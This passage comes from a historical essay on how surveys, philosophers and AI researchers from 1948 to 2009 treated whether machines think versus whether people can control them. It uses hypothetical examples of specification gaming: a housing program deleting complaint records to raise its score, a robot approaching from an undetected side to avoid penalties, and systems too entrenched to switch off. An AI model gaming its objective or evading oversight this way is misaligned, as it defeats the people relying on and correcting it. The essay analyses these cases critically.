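| Computers can cause serious errors because they ignore human factors | Loss of control | 0.41 | 69% |
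| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | Supermachine | 0.58 | 35% |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | Supermachine | 0.28 | 53% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | Supermachine | 0.27 | 14% |

Fear of a computer takeover and belief that computers could think belonged to different factors. Canadians who feared that computers would take over their lives also tended to fear for their jobs, but they were not especially likely to believe that computers could think.

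The loadings call for some caution. Squaring a loading gives roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the factor accounts for. That share is about 31 per cent for the takeover statement but only 7 per cent for the thinking statement, so belief in thinking computers hardly belonged to any group. The seven factors together accounted for only 53 per cent of the variation, which the researchers blamed on sampling error and public confusion about computers. Tone may also have affected the grouping, because every statement in the loss-of-control factor is a complaint, and some people will agree with complaints about almost anything new.

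Only 14 per cent of the Canadians surveyed agreed that computers can think the way humans can, while 28 per cent agreed that computers will take over people's personal lives. Even if everyone who believed in thinking computers also expected a takeover, half of those who expected one, or at least one respondent in seven, did so without agreeing that computers can think. This is evidence against the conditional route, on which people who see no mind in a machine should see no threat in it either.

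The statement about serious errors is the closest to the control question. Wiener's war-game program makes this kind of error when it wins on points but loses the cities, because nobody included the cities in its scoring. By the same arithmetic, at least 55 per cent of the sample agreed with this statement without agreeing that computers can think. Some of them may only have been thinking of mistakes like a wrong electricity bill, since 29 per cent reported trouble with computer errors. Agreeing with an interviewer also takes much less thought than raising the subject oneself. Still, most Canadians accepted the general idea behind Wiener's warning when asked, and they didn't need to believe in machine minds to do so.

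The company had also held discussion groups in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970, where people could raise their own concerns about a possible home computer service. In Montreal, these included loneliness, minds wasting away from lack of exercise, and a fear of "robots" taking over. Some women worried that the computer would do the work that made them useful at home, and that their husbands and children would be able to communicate with it but they would not. Their fear of losing their place in the family did not depend on what objective the machine had.

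### Control by machines or by the people who own them

People who told researchers that they feared losing control might have been worried about the control question, that a machine would act against everyone's wishes. Or they might have meant a different problem, that companies and governments would use machines to run other people's lives.

The Canadian researchers' analysis suggests that people mostly had institutions in mind. Of the various ways the researchers divided the sample, the one that best separated high and low scores on the loss-of-control factor was whether people expected personal information to leak from computer data banks. On a scale where the average score was zero, those who expected leaks scored 0.23 and those who did not scored −0.28. The most fearful people also tended to be outside the mainstream of employment. They had good reason to worry about what an employer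 or a credit agency might find in a file, and a computer that did exactly what it was told would not protect them from that.

American surveys of the 1970s support the same conclusion. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* sponsored a national survey, and Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) quoted some of its results. Fifty-four per cent of the public agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 per cent disagreed. About nine in ten thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers. Yet 75 per cent approved of using them for credit ratings. These answers describe how people felt about organisations, such as banks, that process them by computer, and the programs involved usually do what those organisations want.

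David Ahl repeated some of these questions in a 1975 survey of 843 people in the United States and Germany for the magazine *Creative Computing*. This time only 37 per cent of adults agreed that computers dehumanise society. Ahl took the change as a sign of growing optimism, but about a third of his respondents had studied or worked with computers, so his sample was probably more favourable to computers than the public was. His description of the sample is also unreliable. He says young people and students made up 36 per cent of it, but the magazine's table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, which would make them 64 per cent.

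Ahl opened his article by asking whether people saw the computer as "slave or dictator", but he did not put that choice to respondents in any of his 17 survey statements. Four statements, listed as threats to society, concerned the inescapable influence of computers, dehumanisation, isolation and elections. Nearly half of the adults believed that computer polls and predictions influence election outcomes, which Ahl called a real danger area. That danger comes from voters reacting to a forecast, so it could arise even if the computer made the forecast exactly as its operators intended.

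Sixty-seven per cent of adults agreed with another of Ahl's statements, that programmers and operators make mistakes but computers are, for the most part, error free. Ahl treated this as a fact and counted those who disagreed as wrong. His statement is close to Samuel's view that a machine's faults are really its programmer's. It is true but incomplete, and it encourages people to look for a fault in the staff or the equipment and overlook problems with a goal that seemed sensible when somebody chose it.

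Around 1980, the pollster Louis Harris found that 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, but privacy was still a major concern. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, just over half saw computers as a threat to privacy, and 80 per cent believed that computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

P. R. Morrison's 1983 survey seems to come closest to the control question. He repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in New South Wales, Australia. His largest factor was a set of negative attitudes, whereas Lee's was the view of computers as a beneficial tool. Noble and O'Connor quote Morrison's description of these attitudes, which included concerns about unemployment, dehumanisation and computers' "reliability and power over the lives of individuals".

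Morrison's students worried about control in some sense, but they were probably thinking of employers and offices that relied on computers. Their fear of the computer's power went together with fear of losing jobs and of dehumanisation, much as it had in Canada. A study of accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore, published in 1982, produced a similar factor, on which people described computers as impersonal, cold and unforgiving. They may have called computers unforgiving simply because computers apply a company's rules without exceptions.

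### Statements that merged the two questions

Some researchers connected minds and control more closely than their respondents had. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, gave 100 statements to 121 undergraduates in Illinois and found five factors in their responses. He thought two of the factors reflected a concern that the computer's intelligence might eventually give it control of society, or at least make human thought less special. But none of the statements in those two factors mentions a machine controlling anything. The statements with the highest loadings are that using computers more will devalue people, and that the ability to reflect on personal experience separates people from computers.

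Wagman's other results make his interpretation less likely. The students were most favourable to computers in criminal justice, closely followed by mathematics and politics, and least favourable to them in counselling. People who feared that machines would run society would presumably not favour using them in police work and elections.

Noble and O'Connor's own survey combined the two questions in a single statement. In April 1984 they invited users of a new computer catalogue at the University of New England's library to answer questions at the terminal, and collected 271 usable sets of answers. The statement "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter" had a loading of 0.61 on a factor they called distrust. This is not good evidence that people connected minds with a loss of control, because the researchers had made the connection for them. A user who thought the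 catalogue was mindless but impossible to correct could not say so.

The library users disagreed with this statement more firmly than with any of the other 14 about technology except one, that machines can make important decisions better than people. Among these users, awe at computers also went with approval. The statements that computers stagger the imagination and that there is no limit to what they can do both had higher loadings on a favourable factor than on distrust. In Lee's survey, the same two ideas had gone with finding computers frightening, so awe at computers did not always come with fear of them.

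Researchers still write statements of this kind. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate short descriptions of what AI might do. The 71 descriptions included "AI considers humans as a threat". Someone who thinks this unlikely may doubt that AI will ever be dangerous, or may only doubt that AI can consider anything. It would be clearer to ask how likely an AI system is to prevent people from switching it off.

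### Whether one worry displaces another

Surveys can't show whether attention to one question reduces attention to another, so Hoes and Gilardi's experimental work is more useful here. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that apocalyptic narratives made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. If concern about catastrophic risks had not risen, participants might simply have ignored what they read, and the experiment would not have shown whether one concern displaces the other.

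The result applies less clearly to the question of whether machines can think. Both subjects in the experiment were dangers, and reading about one danger may well make people readier to worry about others. Whether a chess computer understands chess is a puzzle, and someone absorbed in it might not be worrying about machines at all. A closer test of the claim would give one group an article about whether machines think and another group an article on an unrelated subject, then ask both to list the AI issues they think people should discuss.

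Asking people to list their concerns would also avoid reminding them of a particular harm, which questionnaires do when they ask how concerned people are about it. Once reminded, people might give the same answer as before even if they would never have thought of the harm on their own. If the public did neglect the question of control, it did so largely by failing to bring it up.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result also doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The paper contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas about future AI can make documented present harms less visible.

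### Changing the story or the machine's apparent mind

Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, tested whether news stories about runaway technology change what people think of AI. She wrote four versions of an article and gave them to students at an American university. One presented AI as social progress, another presented it as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, a third combined the two, and a fourth used neither. The combined version produced stronger positive emotions. Neither presentation had any other discernible effect on the students' emotions or opinions, including how worried they were and how safe they thought AI was.

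This is weak evidence against the idea that articles about monsters frighten readers or put them off the subject. Each student read only one article, and the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. The students' comments also suggest that they already had a basis for understanding AI, which seems to have come from threatening computers and killer robots in films and television. If so, even the students who read the neutral article had these images in mind, and comparing them with the other students could not show how the images had affected public opinion over several decades.

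Testing the conditional route would require a different experiment that changes only how much of a mind a machine seems to have. Suppose two groups read about the housing program that gets a better score when fewer complaints remain on file. Both groups learn how the manager scores the program, what it has permission to do, and that it has handled 95 per cent of past complaints correctly. One group also reads that the program is aware of its situation, while the other reads that it isn't aware of anything. Everyone then estimates how likely the program is to delete complaints and says whether the manager should keep a separate copy of the file.

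If people reason as the conditional route requires, those who read that the program has no awareness will give lower estimates and see less need for the copy. If both groups give the same estimates but those who read that the program is aware want more safeguards, talk of minds is raising alarm without changing what people expect the machine to do. The experiment should give both groups the same success rate, because people may otherwise assume that an aware program is more capable, and a more capable program might find the shortcut sooner.

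*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative machine minds seem vivid, but concludes that researchers still need to establish how this affects public debate. The surveys of the 1970s show that many people worried about computers without thinking that computers had minds, but they don't show whether those people would have worried more if they had thought so.

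### What people today can show about people then

Experiments on people today are most useful for testing how easily people make a particular inference. If they readily conclude that a machine without a mind is harmless, people in 1960 probably could have too, and Wiener's and Samuel's articles suggest that some did. But such experiments cannot show how often people in 1960 reasoned that way.

Present levels of concern are a much poorer guide. In 1971 only 13 per cent of Canadians reported direct contact with a computer, and about half could not name a company that made them. Eighty-four per cent expected computers to change their own lives only somewhat or not at all. Someone who knew computers only from a printed bill and a few magazine articles had little by which to judge the next article, so it may have influenced them more than a similar one would influence someone who uses AI at work.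 Hoes and Gilardi's participants had also heard years of public argument about AI's dangers, which would make those dangers harder to forget.

Experiments also measure what happens soon after people read something. But a reader who was 20 when *Time* put the Mark III on its cover in 1950 would have lived through almost six decades of articles about thinking machines by 2009.

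## What philosophers and AI researchers argued about, 1965 to 2009

The most famous disputes among philosophers and AI researchers between 1965 and 2009 were mostly about what programs could do, and whether a program that did it would understand anything. This was so even though they had more time than newspaper readers to notice that a question about minds need not be a question about control. The outcome of such a dispute matters to control only if it changes what people should expect a machine to do, or how easily they could correct or stop it.

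### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) complained that other philosophers took perfect robots for granted, though none existed, and asked when to call them conscious. He wrote that the only reasonable question for the time being was how far anyone could program a digital computer to do simple things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

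Dreyfus checked the field's forecasts against its results. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In October 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later difficulty in problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. His example of betting on horses shows how he explained it:

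1. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but almost anything could turn out to matter. The horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner.
2. A program cannot examine every such fact one at a time, because the list has no end.
3. If the program leaves some facts out in advance, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.
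4. People escape this dilemma because they keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without listing them.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would succeed only at tasks where someone could spell out everything relevant beforehand, such as logic or checkers. He thought "the boundary is near" and expanded his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

If Dreyfus was right, nobody needed to plan for digital computers cleverer than people, or for Good's intelligence explosion until someone built a different kind of machine. But people still had to control ordinary programs, which could leave out facts nobody had thought to list, much as the designers of Wiener's war game forgot to give points for cities. Dreyfus's account gave people more reason to be careful about putting such programs in charge of anything open-ended.

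Dreyfus also came close to explaining why it is so hard to give a machine the right purpose. He wrote that some needs begin as a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and people can say what they needed only after finding out what relieves it. A programmer therefore can't always supply the goal as fixed data at the start. Dreyfus used this to argue that computers could not solve open-ended problems. He did not draw the conclusion, which it supports equally well, that a machine that did solve them might be working towards the wrong goal.

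Seymour Papert wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while Dreyfus's paper was in press. He also objected that researchers would learn nothing from knowing that a limit existed unless they knew where it was. Two years later, Papert joined Minsky in worrying about computer control in *Life*.

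Papert's memo gives rare first-hand evidence of how these arguments went in conversation. He had noticed, "sometimes with great amazement", that people easily moved from asking whether anyone could build a mechanical chess champion or secretary to asking whether it would have an inner experience like ours. He asked his readers to resist this shift. He also admitted having to "borrow time from the real problems of robotics" to answer Dreyfus. This fits the competition route, in which the debate took up experts' time, except that Papert took the time from robotics rather than from work on control.

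Dreyfus was right about the timetable, since a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, but he was wrong about the limits of what machines could do. Wollowski (May 2024) judged in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* that systems built on neural networks outperformed people in all four of Dreyfus's areas except problem solving. That exception no longer holds, because AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

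The way recent AI systems succeeded partly supports Hubert Dreyfus. He and his brother Stuart later described two schools of AI, one that worked with symbols and logic and another that imitated neurons and relied on learning. The recent successes came mostly from the learning school, so nobody had to write out rules for what is relevant. But these systems still run on digital computers, which he had thought unsuitable. Because nobody wrote the rules, nobody can check them simply by reading the program, so the part of his critique that held up best makes control look harder.

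### The Chinese room

Dreyfus doubted that computers would ever behave like people, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was willing to suppose that they would. He argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell without being told that he did not eat it. Such programs could give the expected answer, and some researchers said this meant the programs understood the story.

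Searle asked what it would be like to be the computer:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in more symbols. He follows the rules and passes symbols back. Although he doesn't know it, he has received a story and some questions, and he is returning the answers.
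3. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker.
4. The man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Philosophers have never agreed on whether this answer succeeds, but people concerned with control do not need to settle the question. Searle kept the inputs, the program and the outputs fixed and asked only about understanding, so anything that depends on the outputs stays the same whichever side is right.

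In another objection, researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and motors for its limbs. Searle imagined himself in the robot's head, unaware that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs. He concluded that the robot has no beliefs or intentions and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". But if the rules led the robot to swing an arm at someone, the blow would be just as hard as if the robot understood what it was doing.

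The man in Searle's room could also run the housing program from the beginning of this report. The incoming symbols would list the complaints on file, and the rules would tell him to return whichever symbols make the list shorter, including symbols that delete records. He would delete every complaint without knowing that there were any tenants. A clerk who could read the file might ask whether this was what the manager wanted. The man in the room can't, unless the person who wrote the rules anticipated the need. If Searle's argument works, the machine lacks this ordinary safeguard, and nothing in the argument replaces it.

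To conclude that a machine is harmless, a person would also have to assume that only something with real intentions can do serious harm. Searle's 1980 paper does not argue for this assumption, and the robot it describes is a counterexample. Searle made the assumption himself in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book.

One remark in Searle's 1980 paper may have encouraged readers to assume that a computer does only what its programmer intends. Searle wrote that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. By intentionality, philosophers mean the way a thought is about something. The remark sounds a lot like Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's. However, Searle was explaining where the symbols get their meaning, and a program can do things its programmer never intended even when its symbols mean exactly what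 the programmer intended.

In *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, a survey of how people think about AI, Morgan (2018) names Turing's 1950 paper and Searle's as the works that have dominated philosophers' treatment of the subject. This is good evidence that the question of whether machines can think dominated philosophy, although it is one scholar's judgement in a chapter about those same two papers. Counting citations of Searle (1980) and Good (1965) by decade would offer a rough check, but it would exaggerate the difference, because many people who cite Searle are writing about human minds and have no particular interest in machines.

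Searle wanted to find out whether programs could explain human thought. Philosophers of mind would presumably have kept discussing minds whatever engineers did about control, so their interest in the Chinese room is weak evidence that it took attention from anything else. The Chinese room more likely distracted readers who learned from philosophers which question about AI was important.

### Weizenbaum's question about what computers ought to do

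Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, was making a version of this report's central claim by 1972. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that the question "Has the computer captured the essence of man?" was "a diversion and, in that sense, a trap". He thought people had let technology determine which questions they asked. For example, he said they asked what electronic techniques would make enormous data banks safe, when a simpler person would have asked whether anybody needed the data banks.

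Weizenbaum's argument is awkward to cite in favor of paying more attention to control. He would probably have seen whether people can foresee, correct or stop a machine as another question that comes too late, after somebody has already decided to build it.

But Weizenbaum did raise the control question in the same article. A program such as Dendral, which encoded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates knew, was based on explicit theories, so a user who doubted one of its answers could go back to the theory. But governments and armed forces also relied on huge patchworks of programming techniques that were based on no theory anyone could state. His examples were target selection in Vietnam and war games at the Pentagon, and he cited Wiener's 1960 article. If no one can explain why a program chose a target, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the choice was wrong.

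In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum tried to shift the debate from what computers can do to what people ought to let them do. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but says "they ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might even reach correct decisions, but only on grounds that no human being should accept. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the book as distinguishing deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes human judgment.

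The argument applied even to intelligent computers. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile reviewer, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that his book had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He thought a machine's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because it would learn from a different experience of the world. He objected to psychotherapy by computer even if it seemed to work, because he feared it would lead patients to see themselves as objects.

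Weizenbaum therefore thought of control mainly as people's authority over their own decisions. If the manager of the housing company gave the program a better score to aim for, took away its permission to edit the file, and kept a separate copy, that would deal with most of Wiener's worry. Weizenbaum could still object if the program decided which family waited longest for heating, even if it decided fairly and the manager could overrule it, because he objected to delegating the decision at all, however good the machine's objective was.

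The book also describes a control problem. In a passage that Edge reproduces, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer can become so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole. Introducing one may then be "an irreversible commitment". People lose the ability to switch the machine off because they have discarded whatever they used before, even if it never resists them. Minsky had told *Life* much the same about computers that ran an economy. Others at MIT were interested in related problems. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis by Rosenberg (1980), examined why people can't understand large, complex computer systems.

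Like Neisser in *Fortune*, Weizenbaum reasoned in the opposite direction from the conditional route. He thought machines would never share certain human experiences, and he saw this as a reason to keep them away from power. His argument therefore still depended partly on the question he had called a trap, since anyone who disagreed with him about judges could reply by disputing what computers can understand.

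### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Weizenbaum served on the committee of a contest meant to find out whether a program could pass for a person. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, established a yearly prize for the most humanlike program, worth $1,500 at the first contest, and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted Turing test. Shieber, a referee at the first contest, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that two American foundations contributed another $80,000. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee, which spent almost two years planning the contest.

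The committee knew that no existing program could pass the full test, so it limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges typed messages to six programs and two people at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November. Five judges thought the winning program was human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so it could produce nonsense without appearing to fail. Three judges decided that a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because he or she thought no human would know so much.

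Shieber thought that a prize like the Loebner Prize helps only when it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond what current technology can do. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first one, and after that everyone builds bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the aerofoil. He called the Loebner Prize at best "a diversion of effort and attention", by which he meant a diversion from basic research into intelligence. He suggested spending the money on awards for discoveries that would help to reach Turing's goal, and his argument did not concern the control of AI.

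Shieber quotes the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, asking whether, once a computer passed the Turing test, we would "have the right to turn it off". Epstein went on to ask whether it should vote and pay taxes. Turing in 1951 and Minsky in 1970 had discussed whether people could turn a machine off. Epstein assumed they could and asked whether they would be entitled to. This is as clear an example as any of the debate over whether machines can think changing a question about control into one about rights. However, it is a single remark by someone promoting a contest, and the question of rights is a real one if machines can be conscious.

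The prize probably took very little time away from other work, since few AI researchers entered. Shieber thought they stayed away because they had learned how hard the problem was. The prize had more effect on newspapers, which ran headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel".

### Researchers who wanted to drop the test

Some academics defended the test. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, held that being indistinguishable from a person was a proper scientific criterion. But in 1995 two AI researchers told one of the field's main conferences that it was time to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books". Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, had several complaints:

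- The test looks for the absence of a difference. If a judge finds none, the program may be intelligent or the judge may have asked poor questions.
- It gives no credit for partial success, so it can't guide research.
- It rewards deception. A winning program would have to hide its superhuman abilities and persuade the judge that the real person was the machine. Hayes and Ford called the result "an artificial con artist".
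- It makes useful programs look like failures. People called expert systems brittle because they worked only on the tasks their makers had built them for, which nobody holds against other machines.

Whitby complained of much the same misdirection. He, Hayes and Ford all compared AI to aviation, which made little progress while inventors copied birds. They wanted researchers to stop trying to make machines imitate people and instead build tools that extend what people can do.

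These critics offer a check on the competition route. If the thinking question was crowding out the control question, the researchers most eager to drop the thinking question should have had attention to spare for control. Hayes and Ford addressed control in a footnote, where they mentioned that many people worried about what superintelligent machines might do. They suggested that the worry came from imagining a machine with "superhuman political ambition" that was open to human temptations. They agreed that building such a machine might be unwise, but said that even the imitation game didn't require it.

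This is close to Samuel's argument that machines lack a will, with ambition in its place. It has the same gap, because Wiener's war-game program had no political ambition when it sacrificed the cities. Hayes and Ford preferred modest tools and looked forward to machines that would mow lawns and prepare taxes, but these have the same problem on a smaller scale. A mower that scores points for every square metre it cuts may well go through the flower beds, and a tax program that minimises the bill may claim deductions its owner isn't entitled to.

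Their comparison with aviation could have led them to consider control. They listed lateral stability and the control of pitch and yaw among the problems that the Wright brothers solved one by one, but they did not ask what the matching problems would be for a thinking tool. Since these two researchers rejected the Turing test altogether and still said almost nothing about control, it is less likely that the test kept their colleagues from the subject.

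### What the standard textbook taught

Most students of AI since 1995 have probably met both questions in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a talk reported by Information Age, Dermot Turing, Alan Turing's nephew, said that 1,300 universities used the book. He complained that the third edition's only section on the ethics and risks of AI simply quoted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

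That is unfair to the section, which also discusses Good's intelligence explosion and the possibility that success in AI could mean the end of the human race. But he was right about where the subject came in the book. The first edition, in 1995, had a whole chapter on philosophical foundations and only a short section near the end, "What If We Do Succeed?", on the consequences of success. In the 2003 and 2010 editions, the philosophy chapter asked whether machines could act intelligently, then whether they could really think, before turning to ethics and risks. A student who read in order would have reached Searle's Chinese room before any discussion of danger, a thousand pages into the book.

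In the 2020 edition, Russell and Norvig titled the equivalent chapter "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI" and gave much more of it to ethics and safety than to whether machines can think. They also added the difficulty of specifying the right objective to the opening chapter. Coverage of ethics and safety grew as coverage of machine thinking shrank, as we would expect under the competition route. But by then Russell had become one of the best-known advocates of work on control, and AI had become far more capable. Either change could have led them to rearrange the book, regardless of how much space they had once given to the Chinese room.

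## What book reviewers chose to discuss

In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who wrote on the philosophy of science, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* for the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. He focused on government, though the book's long comparison of computing machines with brains could easily have led him to discuss whether machines think. He imagined a machine that would gather facts about a whole population, treat politics as a game, and advise the state which policy was most likely to succeed. He feared a world state that kept most people content through deliberate injustice.

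Wiener quoted much of the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He doubted that such a machine would take power by itself, because it could not yet account for the huge range of things people might do. He was more worried that a few people would use one to control everyone else. That worry is closer to what Canadians told interviewers in 1971 than to his later argument about purposes. Neither he nor the reviewer needed to settle whether the machine could think before discussing it.

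Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) opens with a chapter on whether machines can think and ends with one on how society might control those that do. The last chapter covers Frankenstein, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and unemployment. The title refers only to the subject of the first chapter, so a hurried reviewer could have missed the question of control.

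The subject of Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), was even easier to mistake. Wiener defined a learning machine as one that adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, to do better by some criterion of merit. The control question is then who chose the criterion and whether it is the right one. But Wiener then discussed the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God plays for human souls against the Devil, whom God made. Wiener wrote that God, if less than all-powerful, "may very well lose the game". An inventor can lose to a learning machine in the same way. The book won the 1965 National Book Award for science, philosophy and religion. Its subtitle described it as a comment on cybernetics and religion, so a reviewer could reasonably have written only about God.

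### McCarthy's review of Weizenbaum

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He called it moralistic and incoherent. But he also listed the worries about computers he thought were genuine, including what motives an intelligent machine would have.

McCarthy answered that the machine would have whatever motives people chose to give it. He advised its builders to motivate it at first only to answer questions. He also advised them to ask it for a full picture of the consequences of different actions, rather than how to reach a fixed goal regardless of side effects. Giving it motives like a person's would take extra work.

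This advice would have saved Wiener's bottle manufacturer, because a full picture of maximum productivity would have included six months' worth of unsold bottles. Samuel had also said that a machine's intentions come from its makers, but he found this reassuring, while McCarthy turned it into instructions for the makers. McCarthy still made the task sound too easy, because makers can choose a motive and fail to build it in correctly. One reversed sign could have made Samuel's program learn to lose at checkers. People who rely on a machine's account of the consequences also need some reason to believe it.

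McCarthy's review shows that AI's defenders could discuss more than minds. He was defending the field against a critic who had called the question about the essence of man a trap, and he included a practical passage about control.

### Three reviews of *Mind Children*

Hans Moravec, who directed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would match people within about forty years and later replace them, and he welcomed this. Three very different people reviewed the book for large American publications. They had all been given the same book, so differences in the material can't explain what each chose to discuss.

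In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) wrote in the *Washington Post* that Moravec expected robots to take over the earth and then the universe. Moravec thought only sentimental fools would resist, and that they would fail. Perrin reviewed Moravec's book alongside one about Japanese industry, and used the second book's description of factories that ran unmanned at night to make Moravec's forecast more believable. He didn't mention consciousness or ask whether people could keep control, but he treated losing control as a real possibility.

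Perrin also remarked that "almost no one talks about robots", except perhaps as something funny from a movie. Good had made a similar complaint about science fiction in 1965. Perrin's remark is one man's impression, but it supports the association route better than the competition route, because he thought people were discussing elections and the ozone layer rather than machine minds.

In his *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) quoted Moravec's proposal to make robots safer by giving them two kinds of internal message. A "pleasure" message would make the robot more likely to continue what it was doing, and a "pain" message would tend to interrupt it. If a large, dangerous robot received a pain message whenever it detected a person, it would come to avoid people and injure fewer of them.

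Leithauser objected that Moravec had dropped the quotation marks around "pain", as though a robot's pain were the same as a person's. The objection is fair, but he didn't ask whether the plan would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gains 10 points for delivering a crate and loses 4 for coming near someone on the way. It will still deliver the crate, because it gains 6 points overall. If the penalty is 20 points, the robot will stay away, but it may also learn to approach from a side its detector doesn't cover. An engineer would have to solve both problems whether or not the robot feels pain when it loses points.

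Leithauser's review discussed whether machines can think, but not for most of its length. He was more interested in immortality, and wondered what people would make of Hamlet's speech about death if they copied their minds into machines and never died.

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and raised control in his opening paragraph. He wrote that if human thought is just computation, computers will almost inevitably "become our masters", and that if it isn't, we may expect them to remain subservient. This resembles the conditional route, but it depends on ability rather than consciousness, because a machine that can't do what a brain does will have trouble outwitting people.

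Penrose then described three positions:

- On the strong AI view, the right computation is enough to produce both the brain's abilities and its consciousness.
- On Searle's view, a computer could in principle reproduce everything the brain does, and so control a robot just as a person would, but it would not be conscious.
- On Penrose's own view, the brain does something that no computer of the present kind can reproduce.

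Penrose saw in 1990 that Searle's account of minds offers no protection against machines. He reasoned that if Searle's view is right, machines can still take over, and consciousness on earth will end up "ruled by insentient robots". Only Penrose's own view was reassuring, and it relied on a limit to what computers could do. He took his main examples of that limit from mathematics, where computers have since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

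Later in the review, Penrose discussed control without reference to minds. Computer viruses can spread where nobody wants them without being intelligent or conscious, and Moravec had suggested that they might mutate and evolve outside human control. Penrose was alarmed by how calmly Moravec took this, and found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process.

### A president and his computer

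Penrose's own book, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), opens with a story about the launch of an enormous computer. The president is pleased because it will take over the awkward decisions of state. At the end of the book, a boy in the audience asks what it feels like to be the computer, and the machine can't make sense of his question. Nobody in the story asks which policies the machine will favour, or how a later president could take the decisions back.

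The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* for The New York Review of Books in March 1990. Almost all of his review was about whether the brain is a digital computer. In one example, he considered how to find the distance from London to Brighton on a map. A computer could calculate it from map references, or somebody could lay matches end to end between the two towns on the map. Both methods give the same answer, so a right answer doesn't show how a brain or a machine reached it. Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, likewise took the point of the book to be its attack on the idea that thinking is like the action of a complicated computer.

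Both were right about what the book was for, and Maynard Smith had little reason to bring up control. But he made an argument that would have helped separate the two questions. He could not understand how consciousness could be "an additional cause of thought, or of behavior", beyond what happens physically in the brain. If it isn't, people who want to predict a machine's behaviour can study its workings without considering consciousness.

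### *The Age of Spiritual Machines*

According to Tech Monitor, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers would overtake the human brain in computing power in about 2020. He predicted that people would then copy their minds into machines and live for as long as they kept backups.

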